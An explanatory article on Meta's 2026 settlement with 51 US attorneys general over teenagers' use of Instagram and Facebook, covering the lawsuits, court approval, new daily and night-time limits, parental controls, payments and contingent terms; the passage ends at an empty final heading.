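# Meta's 2026 teen-safety settlement with 51 US attorneys general

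## The lawsuits and the agreement in outline

On 26 August 2026 Meta Platforms, which owns Facebook and Instagram, settled claims by 51 attorneys general that it had designed the two apps to hook children and teenagers and had misled the public about the harm. An attorney general is a government's chief legal officer, and those who signed represent 47 states, three US territories (American Samoa, the Northern Mariana Islands and Puerto Rico) and the District of Columbia. Meta agreed to set default limits on how long and at what hours users under 18 can use the apps, to do more to establish users' ages, and to accept an independent auditor, according to *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). Meta could pay up to $17.1 billion, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026). Chief US District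 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal in Oakland, California, on the day the parties filed it, in the second week of a jury trial. Meta denies the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

### What a state can sue for

An attorney general can sue a company in the state's name to protect its residents, without waiting for an injured resident to come forward. The usual basis is the state's consumer protection law, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. Every state has such a law, but the details vary, and only some require proof that the company knew a statement was false. A state that wins can ask for an injunction (a court order to change the conduct), civil penalties, and in some states disgorgement (giving up the profit the company made from the wrong).

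These laws govern trade, and nobody pays to use Instagram. Meta used this in its defence, arguing that many of the statements the states complained of had nothing to do with a consumer transaction. Gonzalez Rogers had already rejected a similar argument, and she did so again in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). She reasoned that users give Meta their personal data in exchange for the apps and Meta turns that data into advertising revenue, so the exchange counts as trade whether or not money changes hands.

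The states' deception claims concerned Meta's public statements, of which they had gathered more than a hundred. In 2018, for example, Meta told the BBC that wanting to make something addictive played no part in its design process. In 2021 Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told Congress that he did not believe the research suggested that Meta's products were addictive. In their unfairness claims, the states argued that Meta built and released app features that it knew would harm young users.

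They also sued under a federal law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which states can enforce in federal court. COPPA forbids online services from collecting personal data from children under 13 without notifying a parent and getting the parent's consent. It applies to services aimed at children and to others that actually know they are dealing with a child. Meta argued that it did not have to follow COPPA's rules on notice and consent, and did not contend that it had. The District Court therefore ruled before trial that Meta had not complied, but left open whether the law required it to.

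The states targeted Meta's designs and its own statements rather than the posts that teenagers see, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law, generally shields a platform from liability for what its users post. A state that sued over a harmful video would probably lose. It would have a better chance suing over a false statement by a Meta executive, or over a tool that Meta built and could change without changing anyone's posts.

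Section 230 still narrowed the case considerably. In October 2024 Gonzalez Rogers let the lawsuit proceed but limited the unfairness claims to three sets of features: filters that alter a person's appearance, tools for restricting time on the apps, and the Instagram function that lets one person run several accounts. The settlement also changes other features, for instance by hiding the number of likes from teenagers and letting them choose a feed without personal recommendations. The states therefore negotiated changes to features that could no longer support an unfairness claim at trial.

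### From the first investigation to the trial

The dispute goes back to September 2021, when the *Wall Street Journal* published leaked company research on Instagram's effects on teenage girls. That November, a bipartisan group of attorneys general announced an investigation. The states and Meta signed agreements in 2021 and 2023 to pause the legal deadlines for suing. Such agreements are common when a government investigates a company, because they let the government avoid suing early just to protect its claims.

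On 24 October 2023 the states filed their complaint in the federal court for the Northern District of California. There were 33 of them at that point, by the count in ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release*, and 29 by the time of the trial. Other attorneys general, among them those of Massachusetts, Tennessee and Vermont, sued Meta in their own state courts. The federal complaint went to Gonzalez Rogers, who was already handling a large pool of similar suits by school districts and individuals against Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube. (Federal courts call such a pool a multidistrict litigation. One judge manages the cases together through the stages before trial.)

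Meta tried at least three times to end or halt the states' case before a jury could decide it. In 2024 the court denied most of Meta's motion to dismiss, and Meta's main success was getting the case narrowed under Section 230. Meta then asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, which a court grants only if the evidence leaves no real dispute over the facts that matter. Gonzalez Rogers denied the request on 29 June 2026.

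The judge's order is the best guide to what the two sides would have fought over. Meta argued that its denials that its apps are addictive could not be false, because neither of the standard manuals of mental disorders lists "social media addiction" as a diagnosis. The judge did not think the question depended on a diagnosis. Meta's executives had spoken in general terms, and an ordinary listener could take them to mean that the apps are not designed to make teenagers use them compulsively and in ways that harm them. If the evidence showed that the apps are designed that way, a jury could find the denials untrue.

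Meta also argued that the constitutional right to petition the government protected what its executives had told Congress. The judge pointed to evidence that the company had spread the same messages to the public, and held that repeating a statement to Congress does not immunise it. Meta said other remarks were opinions or vague self-praise that no one relies on, but the judge left those for trial as well.

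The judge found that the states had enough evidence to put to a jury, not that Meta had broken consumer protection law. She was also somewhat displeased with the states, because neither side had given her the full list of statements on which the deception claims depended. She repeatedly declined to rule on statements that nobody had identified.

Meta made its last attempt to stop the trial days before it began, asking the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, to halt it. On 10 August the court dismissed Meta's appeal, which relied on Section 230, and refused to halt the trial, as the California Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order* (2026). Jury selection was to begin on 12 August, with opening statements on 18 August.

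California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took the lead at trial. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, calls it a bellwether trial, in which a few plaintiffs go first and the result guides the rest. The Daily Journal, in *Meta's $16.7B deal puts new limits on teens' Facebook, Instagram use* (2026), describes the four as suing over misleading statements, with about two dozen other states pressing COPPA claims. This slightly oversimplifies the split, since the June order deals with consumer protection claims from many more than four states. Mosseri began testifying on Tuesday 25 August and was due back on the stand the next morning, but by then the case had settled.

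### How the court approved it

The parties had been negotiating for more than two years, with technical experts as well as lawyers, according to the *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), posted by the Oregon Department of Justice. Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, and its chief compliance and privacy officer, Michel Protti, signed on 25 August. Dozens of the state signature pages carry the same date, as PPC Land reported in *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). The motion followed on 26 August.

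The parties asked the judge for a consent judgment, which is a settlement that a court enters as its own judgment. It has the court's authority from the start, whereas an ordinary settlement is a contract, and if one side breaks it the other has to sue. Here the court also keeps the power to enforce and modify the terms, most of which last ten years.

Under the precedents cited in the joint motion, the court has discretion over whether to approve a consent judgment, and it should approve one that is "fair, reasonable and equitable" and does not violate the law or public policy. Fairness covers both how the parties reached the deal (procedural fairness) and what it contains (substantive fairness). To show that the process was fair, the parties cited the years of litigation, the experienced lawyers on each side and negotiations at arm's length. On substance, they argued that the limits on teenagers'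 use, the age checks, the tools for parents and the payments address the violations that the states had alleged. The terms must also fall within the general scope of the case and further the aims of the laws behind it.

This test is lenient, as it does not require the judge to decide who would have won or whether the states could have got more. Having settled, the two sides had no reason to point out weaknesses in their agreement, so Judge Gonzalez Rogers did some of the probing herself. She told the lawyers on Wednesday morning that she had received the document at 6 a.m. and was inclined to approve it, the Daily Journal reported. She asked about loopholes in the new parental controls, and about teenagers whose parents cannot or will not supervise their accounts. She also doubted that Meta would ever owe the part of the money that depends on its competitors, since they are not parties to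 the lawsuit. The lawyers replied that various states have cases pending against those companies or are pursuing legislation with similar requirements. She said she would not prolong a case this complicated "for a tweak".

The judge entered the judgment that same Wednesday, 26 August, although some accounts from that day describe it as pending. The California and Minnesota Attorney General's Offices both announced a deal that was still subject to court approval, and JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) refers to a proposed judgment. MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026) reported the approval at 21:29 GMT, which is 2:29 in the afternoon in Oakland. The court's docket confirms the date, according to ComplexDiscovery, and Mealey's *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction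 MDL* (2026) gives the same one. The court had originally allowed until 9 September for responses to the motion and until 16 September for replies, but the judge ruled without waiting for either.

Most of the deadlines run from the agreement's "effective date", Thursday 27 August 2026, which was the first business day after the federal court entered the judgment.

The federal judgment resolves the complaint of the 29 states that were plaintiffs in Oakland. The other 22 signatories (18 states, the District of Columbia and three territories) each need a separate court-approved judgment, and Meta does not owe a signatory the first of its guaranteed annual payments until that signatory has its judgment, as PPC Land explains.

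### Who signed and who did not

News reports gave different totals for the states involved, mostly because they counted different things. The table groups the 50 states, the District of Columbia and the three territories by their status at the end of August 2026.

| Position | Number | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiffs in the federal case who signed | 29 | West: Arizona, California, Colorado, Hawaii, Idaho, Oregon, Washington. Midwest: Illinois, Indiana, Kansas, Minnesota, Nebraska, Ohio, South Dakota, Wisconsin. South: Delaware, Kentucky, Louisiana, Maryland, North Carolina, South Carolina, Virginia, West Virginia. Northeast: Connecticut, Maine, New Jersey, New York, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island |
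| Other states that signed | 18 | Alabama, Alaska, Arkansas, Georgia, Iowa, Massachusetts, Michigan, Mississippi, Missouri, Montana, Nevada, New Hampshire, North Dakota, Oklahoma, Tennessee, Utah, Vermont, Wyoming |
| Federal district and territories that signed | 4 | District of Columbia, American Samoa, Northern Mariana Islands, Puerto Rico |
| State with a separate settlement | 1 | Texas |
| States with no settlement | 2 | Florida, New Mexico |

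The first two rows add up to the 47 settling states, and the first three add up to the 51 signatories. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) refers to 52 attorneys general in its text but 51 in the web page's short description, and does not explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that the 52 includes Texas, which is how ComplexDiscovery reads the number. Business Standard's *Meta's $18 billion social media settlement* supports this, reporting that Meta said it had struck the Texas deal separately but counted it in its total of about $18 billion. Texas would also explain the "48-state settlement" in WPTV's *Florida now the sole state to reject share*. MLex's figure of 27 attorneys general matches no list in the court papers and is probably a mistake.

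Texas was never part of the federal case. Its attorney general, Ken Paxton, declined to join the joint settlement and announced a separate one worth more than $1 billion on the same day. Many of the Texas settlement's product terms resemble those of the larger agreement, including a two-hour daily limit for teenagers, but the Oakland judgment does not bind or protect Texas.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, rejected the joint deal as insufficient and said the state would take its own case to trial. New Mexico had already won a judgment against Meta earlier in the year. The deal ended one federal lawsuit by 29 states, along with separate suits and investigations by other signatories, though Frigerio (2026), in *Florida rejects Meta's $18B settlement in federal social media safety lawsuit*, and some others describe it as settling a single federal lawsuit by more than 50 attorneys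 general. The deal also settled older privacy claims over Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that collected Facebook users' data during the 2016 presidential campaign.

The judgment includes Meta's denial of liability. According to the joint motion, the company maintained that its actions were "reasonable and lawful at all times". Under its terms, the settlement is not an admission of wrongdoing and sets no precedent or standard of care abroad or in any US state that did not take part. It is also inadmissible as evidence in other proceedings, except where a court needs it to approve, interpret or enforce the deal, PPC Land reports.

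Those clauses are useful to Meta because it also faces lawsuits from others besides the attorneys general. Hundreds of school districts and individuals still have similar claims before Gonzalez Rogers against Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube, and the next bellwether trial in those cases is due in February 2027. Another group of cases is under way in a state court in Los Angeles, where a jury awarded one plaintiff $6 million against Meta and YouTube in March 2026.

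## What changes for users under 18

The agreement covers 13- to 17-year-olds who use Instagram or Facebook in a settling state, based on the birthday they gave or Meta's estimate of their age. Instagram already puts these users in Teen Accounts, a set of stricter default settings that Meta launched in 2024, and many of the terms keep or extend those settings. The largest change is to how Meta limits teenagers' time on Instagram, which has so far reminded them to close the app but must now lock them out under the agreement.

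### The daily limit and the night block

Teen users get two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook combined. Scrolling on either app counts toward the limit, according to Meta's *Our Agreement With US State Attorneys General*, and Meta adds up the time across accounts if it detects that one person has several. After two hours, only direct messages and settings still work, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A teenager needs a parent's permission to turn the limit off.

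Meta can only add up time across accounts that it has linked. A teenager with a second account that Meta has not linked to the first would get another two hours on it, or no limit if Meta thinks the account belongs to an adult.

Both apps also lock by default between midnight and 6 a.m. During those hours teenagers cannot post, look at their feed or watch Reels, Instagram's short videos. Here too, only a parent can lift the block, according to the California Attorney General. IAPP reports that the hours follow the time zone on the teenager's device. Changing that setting might therefore move the block unless Meta checks it against other information.

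Direct messages are exempt from both limits. Meta's reason is that teenagers should be able to stay in touch with friends and family, but the exemption isn't limited to family or emergencies, so teenagers can still use group chats all night. The agreement also makes an exception for videos of 22 minutes or more, about the length of a half-hour television episode without advertisements.

Stricter limits apply only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube adopt equivalent ones. The table compares both stages with Instagram's earlier defaults.

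| | Instagram's earlier defaults | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily use | Reminder to close the app after 60 minutes | Instagram and Facebook lock after two hours combined | Each app locks after one hour |
| Night | Muted notifications and a reminder to close the app, 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. | Both apps lock, midnight to 6 a.m. | Both apps lock, 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Who can loosen the setting | A parent if the teenager is under 16, otherwise the teenager | A parent | A parent |
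| How long Meta must keep it | No commitment | Five years | Ten years |

Meta already offered this lock as an option. Its *Introducing Instagram Teen Accounts* (2024) told parents they could set a daily limit after which their teenager could no longer open Instagram, or block the app at chosen hours, but they had to find these tools and switch them on. Under the agreement, the lock is on unless a parent switches it off. This should affect far more teenagers, because it includes those whose parents never open the settings.

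The settlement changes more for users aged 16 and 17 than for younger teenagers. Meta's *Instagram Teen Accounts*, a guide for parents, explains that users under 16 need a parent's permission to make their settings less strict. Users aged 16 and 17 could do this alone, but they will now need a parent's permission to loosen the daily limit or the night block.

The second stage would halve the time allowed for some teenagers but not all. The California Attorney General's summary says the limit drops from two hours to one, while Meta says it drops to one hour *per app*. Infobae's *Instagram dejará que los adolescentes desactiven el algoritmo* (2026) reports that the New York attorney general also describes the limit as per app. Under a per-app limit, a teenager who uses only Instagram would lose an hour a day. One who splits the time evenly between Instagram and Facebook would lose nothing,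 because the two one-hour limits still add up to two hours. The longer night block would be the only tighter restriction for that teenager.

Meta has committed to both limits for only five years unless the second stage begins, while most of the agreement's terms last ten years.

### Notifications and prompts

Meta must mute push notifications to teen users by default between 8 a.m. and 3 p.m., except for direct messages and alerts about account safety or security. The apps stay open during this time, and any use counts towards the two hours. Mahoney, Meta's chief legal officer, spoke of "usage limits during school hours" when the company announced the deal, but Meta's description of this "School Mode" includes nothing that would stop a pupil from using the apps in class.

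Meta must also mute notifications at night, for slightly longer than the apps are locked, according to IAPP. This adds little on Instagram, where Meta already mutes teenagers' notifications by default from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and sends automatic replies to messages. If the rivals join, the second-stage block will close the apps during those same hours.

Teenagers will see a notice after every 15 minutes of continuous use of the apps. At 60 and 90 minutes of total use in a day, further prompts will encourage them to pause. They can keep using the apps after any of these messages.

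Instagram has used similar reminders for years. Meta's *Raising the Standard for Protecting Teens and Supporting Parents Online* (2021) introduced "Take a Break", an optional reminder for people who had been scrolling for a while. Instagram already notified users when they reached a daily amount of time they had chosen. The company reported that more than 90% of teenagers who set the break reminders kept them on, but that figure leaves out teenagers who never set them and doesn't show whether those who did stopped scrolling. The new notices go to every teen user, not only those who opt in.

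### The feed, autoplay and likes

Instagram and Facebook normally use recommendation systems to fill a user's feed with posts likely to hold that person's attention, many from strangers. The agreement requires Meta to offer teen users a feed without this personalisation. On Instagram, the version Meta is now launching shows only posts from accounts the teenager follows, newest first.

The personalised feed remains the default. Meta must offer the plain feed to each new teen account within ten days of detecting it, Infobae reports, and repeat the offer every 90 days unless the teenager turns the reminders off. It may not preselect an answer. A supervising parent (an adult linked to the teenager's account through Meta's parental controls) can make the plain feed the default, and the teenager then needs that parent's approval to return to a less restrictive setting.

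Meta long resisted offering such a default to anyone. Engadget's *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out* quotes Mosseri saying in 2024 that the company had tested it several times. He said some people liked it and many forgot they had it on, but on average participants used Instagram less and less and reported being less satisfied. Their friends then used the app less too, he said. Mosseri meant this as an argument against the feature, and he gave no figures in the quoted remarks. But if he was right about the drop in use, the option could reduce teenagers' time on Instagram more than another reminder would, at least among those who choose it. Adults in the United States do not get the option.

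Videos will still play automatically unless the teenager turns autoplay off, after which each new video takes a tap or a swipe. A parent can require autoplay to be off. PBS, the US public broadcaster, notes that critics have long faulted Meta for safety features that users have to turn on themselves, and that the autoplay and chronological feed settings still work this way.

By default, teen users will not see the number of likes and reactions on posts, whether their own or other people's.

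### Filters, content and contact

The settlement's ban on filters that imitate cosmetic surgery mostly confirms Meta's existing policy of blocking them for teenagers, but it adds a block on "extreme makeup" filters.

The content rules change even less. Meta promises to maintain its current standards, under which teenagers start with a "13+" setting modelled on film ratings. Meta announced this setting in October 2025, and MitchellNow's *South Dakota Attorney General Marty Jackley Praises Meta's New Teen Safety Measures* described it then as PG-13, with no sex, drugs or dangerous stunts. Meta will also keep preventing teenagers from following accounts it considers inappropriate for their age. The digital rights group EFF (2026) worries about this part of the deal because it seems to let attorneys general enforce a category that Meta has struggled to apply without also hiding sexual health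 information.

To limit contact from strangers, Meta will keep teenagers' Instagram accounts private by default, keep similar settings on Facebook, and continue to restrict messages from adults whose behaviour looks suspicious. It has also agreed to make it harder for those adults to find or follow teenagers.

The agreement requires Meta to reply to 90% of teenagers' reports within six hours. In its public summary, Meta promises only to work on response times. The target measures how fast Meta replies, so the company could meet it and still reject most of the complaints. It could also take longer than six hours on one report in ten, and those might well be the difficult ones.

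EPIC, a privacy advocacy group in Washington, calls the new commitments an improvement but points out that many of them overlap with Teen Accounts and existing state laws. That criticism is fair for the rules on content, contact and cosmetic-surgery filters. The states still gained something there, because Meta introduced Teen Accounts voluntarily and could have weakened them at any time. It must now keep these protections or answer to a court. The criticism is less convincing for the daily limit and the night block, which lock teens out instead of just showing them a reminder.

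### What a parent sees and can change

A supervising parent can loosen the settings by lifting the two-hour limit and the night block, or tighten them by requiring the non-personalised feed and no autoplay. Meta must encourage parents to set up supervision, but under the agreement parents do not have to do so.

Supervision also shows parents a lot about their teenager's life online. Before the settlement, parents could already see whom their teenager had messaged in the past seven days, but not the messages themselves. Meta also shows them whom the teenager has blocked, and notifies them when the teenager gains a follower, follows a new account, or reports something and chooses to share the report. In February 2026 the company announced alerts for parents whose teenagers repeatedly search for terms related to suicide or self-harm. The South Dakota Attorney General welcomed the alerts in *Attorney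 General Jackley Thanks Meta For Efforts to Improve Youth Safety* (2026).

Under the agreement, Meta will also notify parents when a teenager links a secondary account or interacts with a potentially suspicious account. It will send parents regular updates on how much the teenager uses the apps and on any attempt to change the protective settings.

EFF objects that in most cases teenagers can loosen the limits only through their parents, and only by letting those parents see a great deal about their contacts and activity. This changes little for a 14-year-old on Instagram. A 17-year-old who wants another half hour in the evening could previously dismiss a reminder, but will now have to let a parent see whom they talk to. Some parents will think that reasonable at 17, but for a teenager who is hiding a relationship or seeking help with trouble at home, it may be too much to reveal.

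The effect of the rules also varies widely by family. A teenager whose parent lifts all the restrictions has no time limit. If no adult will set up supervision, which was one of Gonzalez Rogers's worries, the teenager cannot loosen the limits even for a good reason.

Another weakness is that the agreement requires little proof that the adult supervising an account is the teenager's parent or guardian. Meta's public summary of the terms describes several new powers for parents but no check on the relationship. An older friend or a cousin with an adult account might therefore be able to take on the role and switch the limits off. How often this happens will depend on what Meta asks for when an adult links to an account, and the company has a commercial interest in not making that step too difficult.

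### A school day under each stage

For example, a 15-year-old might have Instagram and Facebook accounts that Meta has correctly connected, and no parent who has changed the defaults. Under the first-stage limits, the teenager opens Instagram at 6:45 a.m. and scrolls until 7:10, seeing one notice at 7:00. From 8 a.m., the phone shows no notifications about new posts or likes, but a friend's direct message still comes through during the second lesson.

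At lunch the teenager spends another 20 minutes on Instagram, which brings the total to 45. On the way home, the teenager uses Facebook from 3:30 to 3:50 p.m., and the one-hour prompt appears at 3:45 along with another 15-minute notice. After dinner, 40 minutes of Reels starting at 7:00 bring the total to 105 minutes, with the 90-minute prompt at 7:25. When the teenager picks up the phone again at 9:30, 15 minutes are left. Both apps lock at 9:45 p.m., and only messages and settings work after that. The midnight block doesn't affect the rest of this evening because the day's time has already run out, but it keeps the teenager from starting on the next day's allowance before 6 a.m.

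Under the second-stage limits, a teenager with the same habits has only a ten-minute morning session because Instagram does not open until 7:00 a.m. After lunch, the teenager has used half of Instagram's hour. The evening session ends when Instagram locks at 7:30 p.m. The teenager still has 40 minutes left on Facebook and can go back to it at 9:30 and stay until the night block begins at 10:00.

The total comes to 110 minutes, compared with 120 under the first stage. It would be 80 if the teenager had no interest in Facebook after dinner. The second stage would therefore cut this 15-year-old's time on the apps by 10 to 40 minutes a day, and would make the most difference for a teenager who likes one app much more than the other.

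### What the agreement leaves out

The limits apply only to Instagram and Facebook. IAPP says the two-hour limit covers "all Meta platforms", but Meta names only those two apps in its account. A teenager who reaches the daily limit can still use WhatsApp and Threads, which Meta also owns, as well as other companies' apps.

The agreement's definitions also exclude AI features and chatbots. Meta therefore has no duty under the agreement to count teenagers' conversations with Meta AI, the assistant built into Instagram, towards the two hours or to end them at midnight.

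Meta may lock the assistant anyway. If the app shuts down everything except messages and settings, as IAPP describes, an assistant anywhere else in the app would shut down too. One that teenagers reach through their message inbox could stay available all night. The agreement lets Meta choose either design and switch later.

Meta's existing supervision tools show parents the topics their teenager has asked Meta AI about in the past seven days. But this feature predates the settlement, and given the exclusion, the states would probably have trouble using the judgment to stop Meta from withdrawing it. The gap is large for an agreement that will mostly run until 2036, because teenagers could come to spend much more of their Instagram time with a chatbot than they do now.

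### What Meta has switched on so far

The main product deadlines fall four and six months after the effective date, on 27 December 2026 and 27 February 2027. The later date is the general compliance deadline, according to a summary by Kentucky's attorney general that Infobae cites. Meta is releasing the measures in two groups to match these deadlines, so the earlier one presumably covers the group it is launching now.

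The first group of changes consists of the feed without recommendations, the 15-minute notices, and prompts to pause at 60 and 90 minutes. *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported on 2 December that Instagram had promised on its help page to add new protections in December and more in 2027. Two days later, Engadget described the feed option as rolling out to teenagers in "most" states, on both Facebook and Instagram.

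Meta has not named the states it left out, according to Clubic's *Meta propose un fil sans recommandations aux ados américains*. Florida and New Mexico are the most likely, since neither has settled with the company.

Reports differ on how much control the new feed setting gives teenagers. In August Meta wrote that teenagers would be able to make the non-personalised feed their default. Clubic reports that only a supervising parent can do this, and that the teenager can still switch to the personalised feed. If so, Meta is currently offering less than it described, and a teenager without a supervising parent would have to select the non-personalised feed at each visit. However, Infobae and Hutchinson both describe an option that teenagers can choose themselves, so Clubic may have misread the help page. Meta also has until the deadline to adjust the feature.

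The two-hour limit, night block, muted notifications during school hours and hidden likes are all due in 2027. The rules on parental permission had also not changed by November 2026. When Meta extended its AI age estimates to Instagram users worldwide that month, still only under-16s needed a parent's permission to loosen their settings, according to Kravchenko in *Meta rolls out AI age checks on Instagram worldwide*. For now, a 16-year-old who opens Instagram at 3 a.m. gets a reminder to close it but can keep scrolling.

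## What Meta pays and what it gets in return

Meta must pay the 51 signatories at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and could owe them another $5 billion if its rivals accept similar rules. In return, the signatories give up their claims against the company. People cite several different totals for this money, two of which come from Meta.

### Why the totals differ

The main payment is up to $16.68 billion. Meta also owes $459.3 million for older privacy claims over Cambridge Analytica, which brings the total to the $17.1 billion that most attorneys general announced. MLex (2026) reported that Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, told reporters the total includes the Cambridge Analytica money. Reports of $16.7 billion, such as the Daily Journal's, apparently leave it out.

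Meta (2026) told investors that about 70% of the money is guaranteed. Seventy per cent of the $16.68 billion main payment is $11.68 billion, and adding the Cambridge Analytica payment brings the guaranteed minimum to $12.14 billion. The remaining 30% of the main payment, about $5 billion, depends on what the rivals do. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, give nearly the same split, with $12 billion guaranteed and roughly $5 billion contingent.

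The separate Texas deal, worth "over $1 billion" according to ESG Dive, brings the total to the roughly $18 billion that Meta announced in August. Meta described $12.7 billion of that as guaranteed and $5.3 billion as contingent. The maximum rose to about $18.59 billion in October, when Meta (2026) published its third-quarter results.

The total most likely rose because the August figure left out the Cambridge Analytica money and the October figure included it. If the $18 billion covered the full $17.1 billion, only about $0.9 billion would remain for Texas, less than Texas announced. If it covered only the $16.68 billion, Texas would get about $1.3 billion. The October figure implies a similar amount, between $1.3 billion and $1.5 billion.

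| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $16.68 billion | Main payment to the 51 signatories, including the contingent part |
| $459.3 million | Cambridge Analytica claims |
| $17.1 billion | The most the 51 signatories can receive |
| $12.1 billion | The least they can receive |
| About $18 billion | Meta's August total, with Texas |
| $18.59 billion | Meta's October ceiling, with Texas |
| $9.89 billion | The charge Meta took in its accounts |

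The agreement also sets up a $75 million fund for the states' costs. Adding this would raise the rounded totals to $12.2 billion and $17.2 billion, so the published figures either exclude it or already include it in the main payment.

### What ten years of instalments are worth

Meta will pay in annual instalments over ten years. The 22 signatories outside the federal case may have to wait longer than the 29 plaintiffs for their first instalment, since they still need their own judgments.

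Money that arrives in 2035 is worth less than money that arrives now, because whoever holds it in the meantime can invest it. The usual way to allow for this is to calculate a present value, the amount Meta would have to set aside today, at a given rate of return, to cover every payment. If the guaranteed $12.1 billion comes in ten equal instalments of $1.21 billion, and Meta pays the first one immediately, the present value at a discount rate r is

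$$PV = 1.21 \times \left(1 + \frac{1}{1+r} + \frac{1}{(1+r)^2} + \dots + \frac{1}{(1+r)^9}\right)$$

At a discount rate of 5%, the sum in brackets is 8.11 and the present value is $9.8 billion. The last instalment is worth 64 cents on the dollar. The present value would be $10.6 billion at 3% and $9.1 billion at 7%. At 5%, the full $17.1 billion would be worth $13.9 billion if it were paid on the same schedule, but it would actually be worth less because the contingent part cannot start until the rivals have met the conditions.

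The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) calls the settlement a fraction of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. That comparison overstates the burden because it sets ten years of payments against one year of revenue. Meta took in $64.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate a guaranteed instalment of $1.21 billion is less than two days' revenue.

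### The charge in Meta's accounts

Meta told investors in August to expect a charge of about $10 billion, and in October it booked $9.89 billion, well below the $12.7 billion it had described as guaranteed. Discounting probably explains the gap, since ten equal payments totaling $12.7 billion have a present value of about $9.9 billion at a rate of 6%. Meta may also have set some of the money aside earlier, as it had already reported $2.40 billion of legal charges in its second-quarter results (Meta, 2026).

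On either explanation, the charge seems to include nothing for the contingent payments. American accounting rules require a company to book a legal loss once it is probable and can reasonably be estimated. Meta therefore appears not to regard the extra $5.3 billion as a probable cost, even though it included the sum in the total it publicized and is publicly urging its rivals to meet the conditions.

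The settlement charge reduced Meta's operating income for the quarter from $22.88 billion to $12.99 billion, a drop of more than two-fifths. TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip* understates this effect when it reports that the payout barely affected the company's bottom line. The claim is better supported over the longer run, because Meta has recorded most of the cost at once and will pay it over a decade. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, mentioned legal costs only briefly on the call with investors.

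### The tax clause

The agreement labels at least 50% of the money as restitution, meaning compensation for harm. Without that label, Meta could not deduct this share from its taxable income. Federal tax law generally bars companies from deducting payments to a government over a violation or possible violation of the law, but it makes an exception for restitution that a settlement identifies as such.

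Deducting half of the guaranteed $12.1 billion, or about $6 billion, would save Meta around $1.27 billion over the ten years at the federal corporate tax rate of 21%. If Meta also paid all the contingent money and half of it counted as restitution, the saving would rise to about $1.8 billion. Meta's overall tax rate is lower than 21%. In its second-quarter results, the company expected a rate of 15 to 17% for 2026, which would put the saving on the guaranteed money between $0.9 billion and $1 billion.

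Labeling the money as restitution does not guarantee that Meta can deduct it. If the tax authorities challenge the deduction, Meta has to show that the money was restitution, which could be difficult when a state spends its share on something unrelated to young people's use of social media. The rule also excludes reimbursement of a government's legal costs, so Meta probably can't deduct the $75 million fund.

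Meta's October results suggest that it expects the $9.89 billion charge to save it roughly $0.7 billion in tax. Meta reported that earnings would have been $3.57 a share higher without the charge. Its net income of $9.86 billion came to $3.83 a share, which implies about 2.57 billion shares, so the charge reduced profit after tax by about $9.2 billion, roughly $0.7 billion less than the charge itself. Deducting half the charge would save slightly more than this at a 15% tax rate and over $1 billion at 21%.

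Either way, the federal government bears the cost of the deduction. The label was an easy concession for the states because they lose nothing by agreeing to it.

### When Meta owes the contingent money

Meta owes the last $5 billion only if all of these conditions are met:

1. Snap, TikTok and YouTube, the three rivals that the agreement names, all adopt the second-stage limits for teenagers: one hour a day, and a block from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.
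2. All three check users' ages to an equivalent standard.
3. All three accept an audit.
4. Any of the three with annual profits above $10 billion also owes the states a sum matching Meta's contingent payment.

The agreement uses a related test, industry-wide adoption, to decide when Meta's own limits become stricter. The test is met only when all three rivals are either legally bound by equivalent limits and age checks or verifiably apply them. The same condition covers any new app that grows enough to qualify, so a company that doesn't exist yet could delay the stricter limits.

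The rivals could pass this test without paying anyone. Suppose new laws required all three to impose the one-hour limit, the night block and the age checks, but no court or settlement required them to pay the states. Meta would then have to tighten its own limits, and teenagers would get the stricter rules on every app. But Meta would not owe the $5 billion, because YouTube would owe the states no matching sum. That would be a good result for Meta, which would face the same restrictions as its competitors and save nearly a third of the main payment.

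In its announcement, Meta names only YouTube and TikTok in the conditions, and says that half of the contingent money depends on YouTube's payment and half on TikTok's. The filed agreement also names Snap and has no such split. States Newsroom repeated the two-company version, reporting that Meta would pay if both companies adopted the measures and each agreed to pay the states about $5.3 billion.

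Meta may have left Snap out of its announcement because Snap, with profits far below $10 billion, would not have to pay. But Snap would still have to adopt the limits. If YouTube and TikTok accepted all the terms and paid in full but Snap refused, Meta would owe the 51 signatories none of the contingent money under the filed agreement, while readers of its announcement would expect $5.3 billion to reach the states.

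The agreement does not bind any of the three rivals, and it gives them little reason to join. If YouTube and TikTok joined on Meta's terms, each would pay more than $5 billion and lose some of its teenage users' time. Meta is trying to add public pressure, and Fortune (2026) reports that Meta posted an open letter aimed at its rivals on the day of the settlement. The states have more power to change the rivals' position because they can sue or pass laws.

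By Meta's figures, meeting the conditions would bring the states $5.3 billion from Meta and the same from each of its two largest rivals, or $15.9 billion in all. That is more than the $12.7 billion the states are sure of, which is why critics object that the settlement pays them to bind Meta's competitors.

### One state's share

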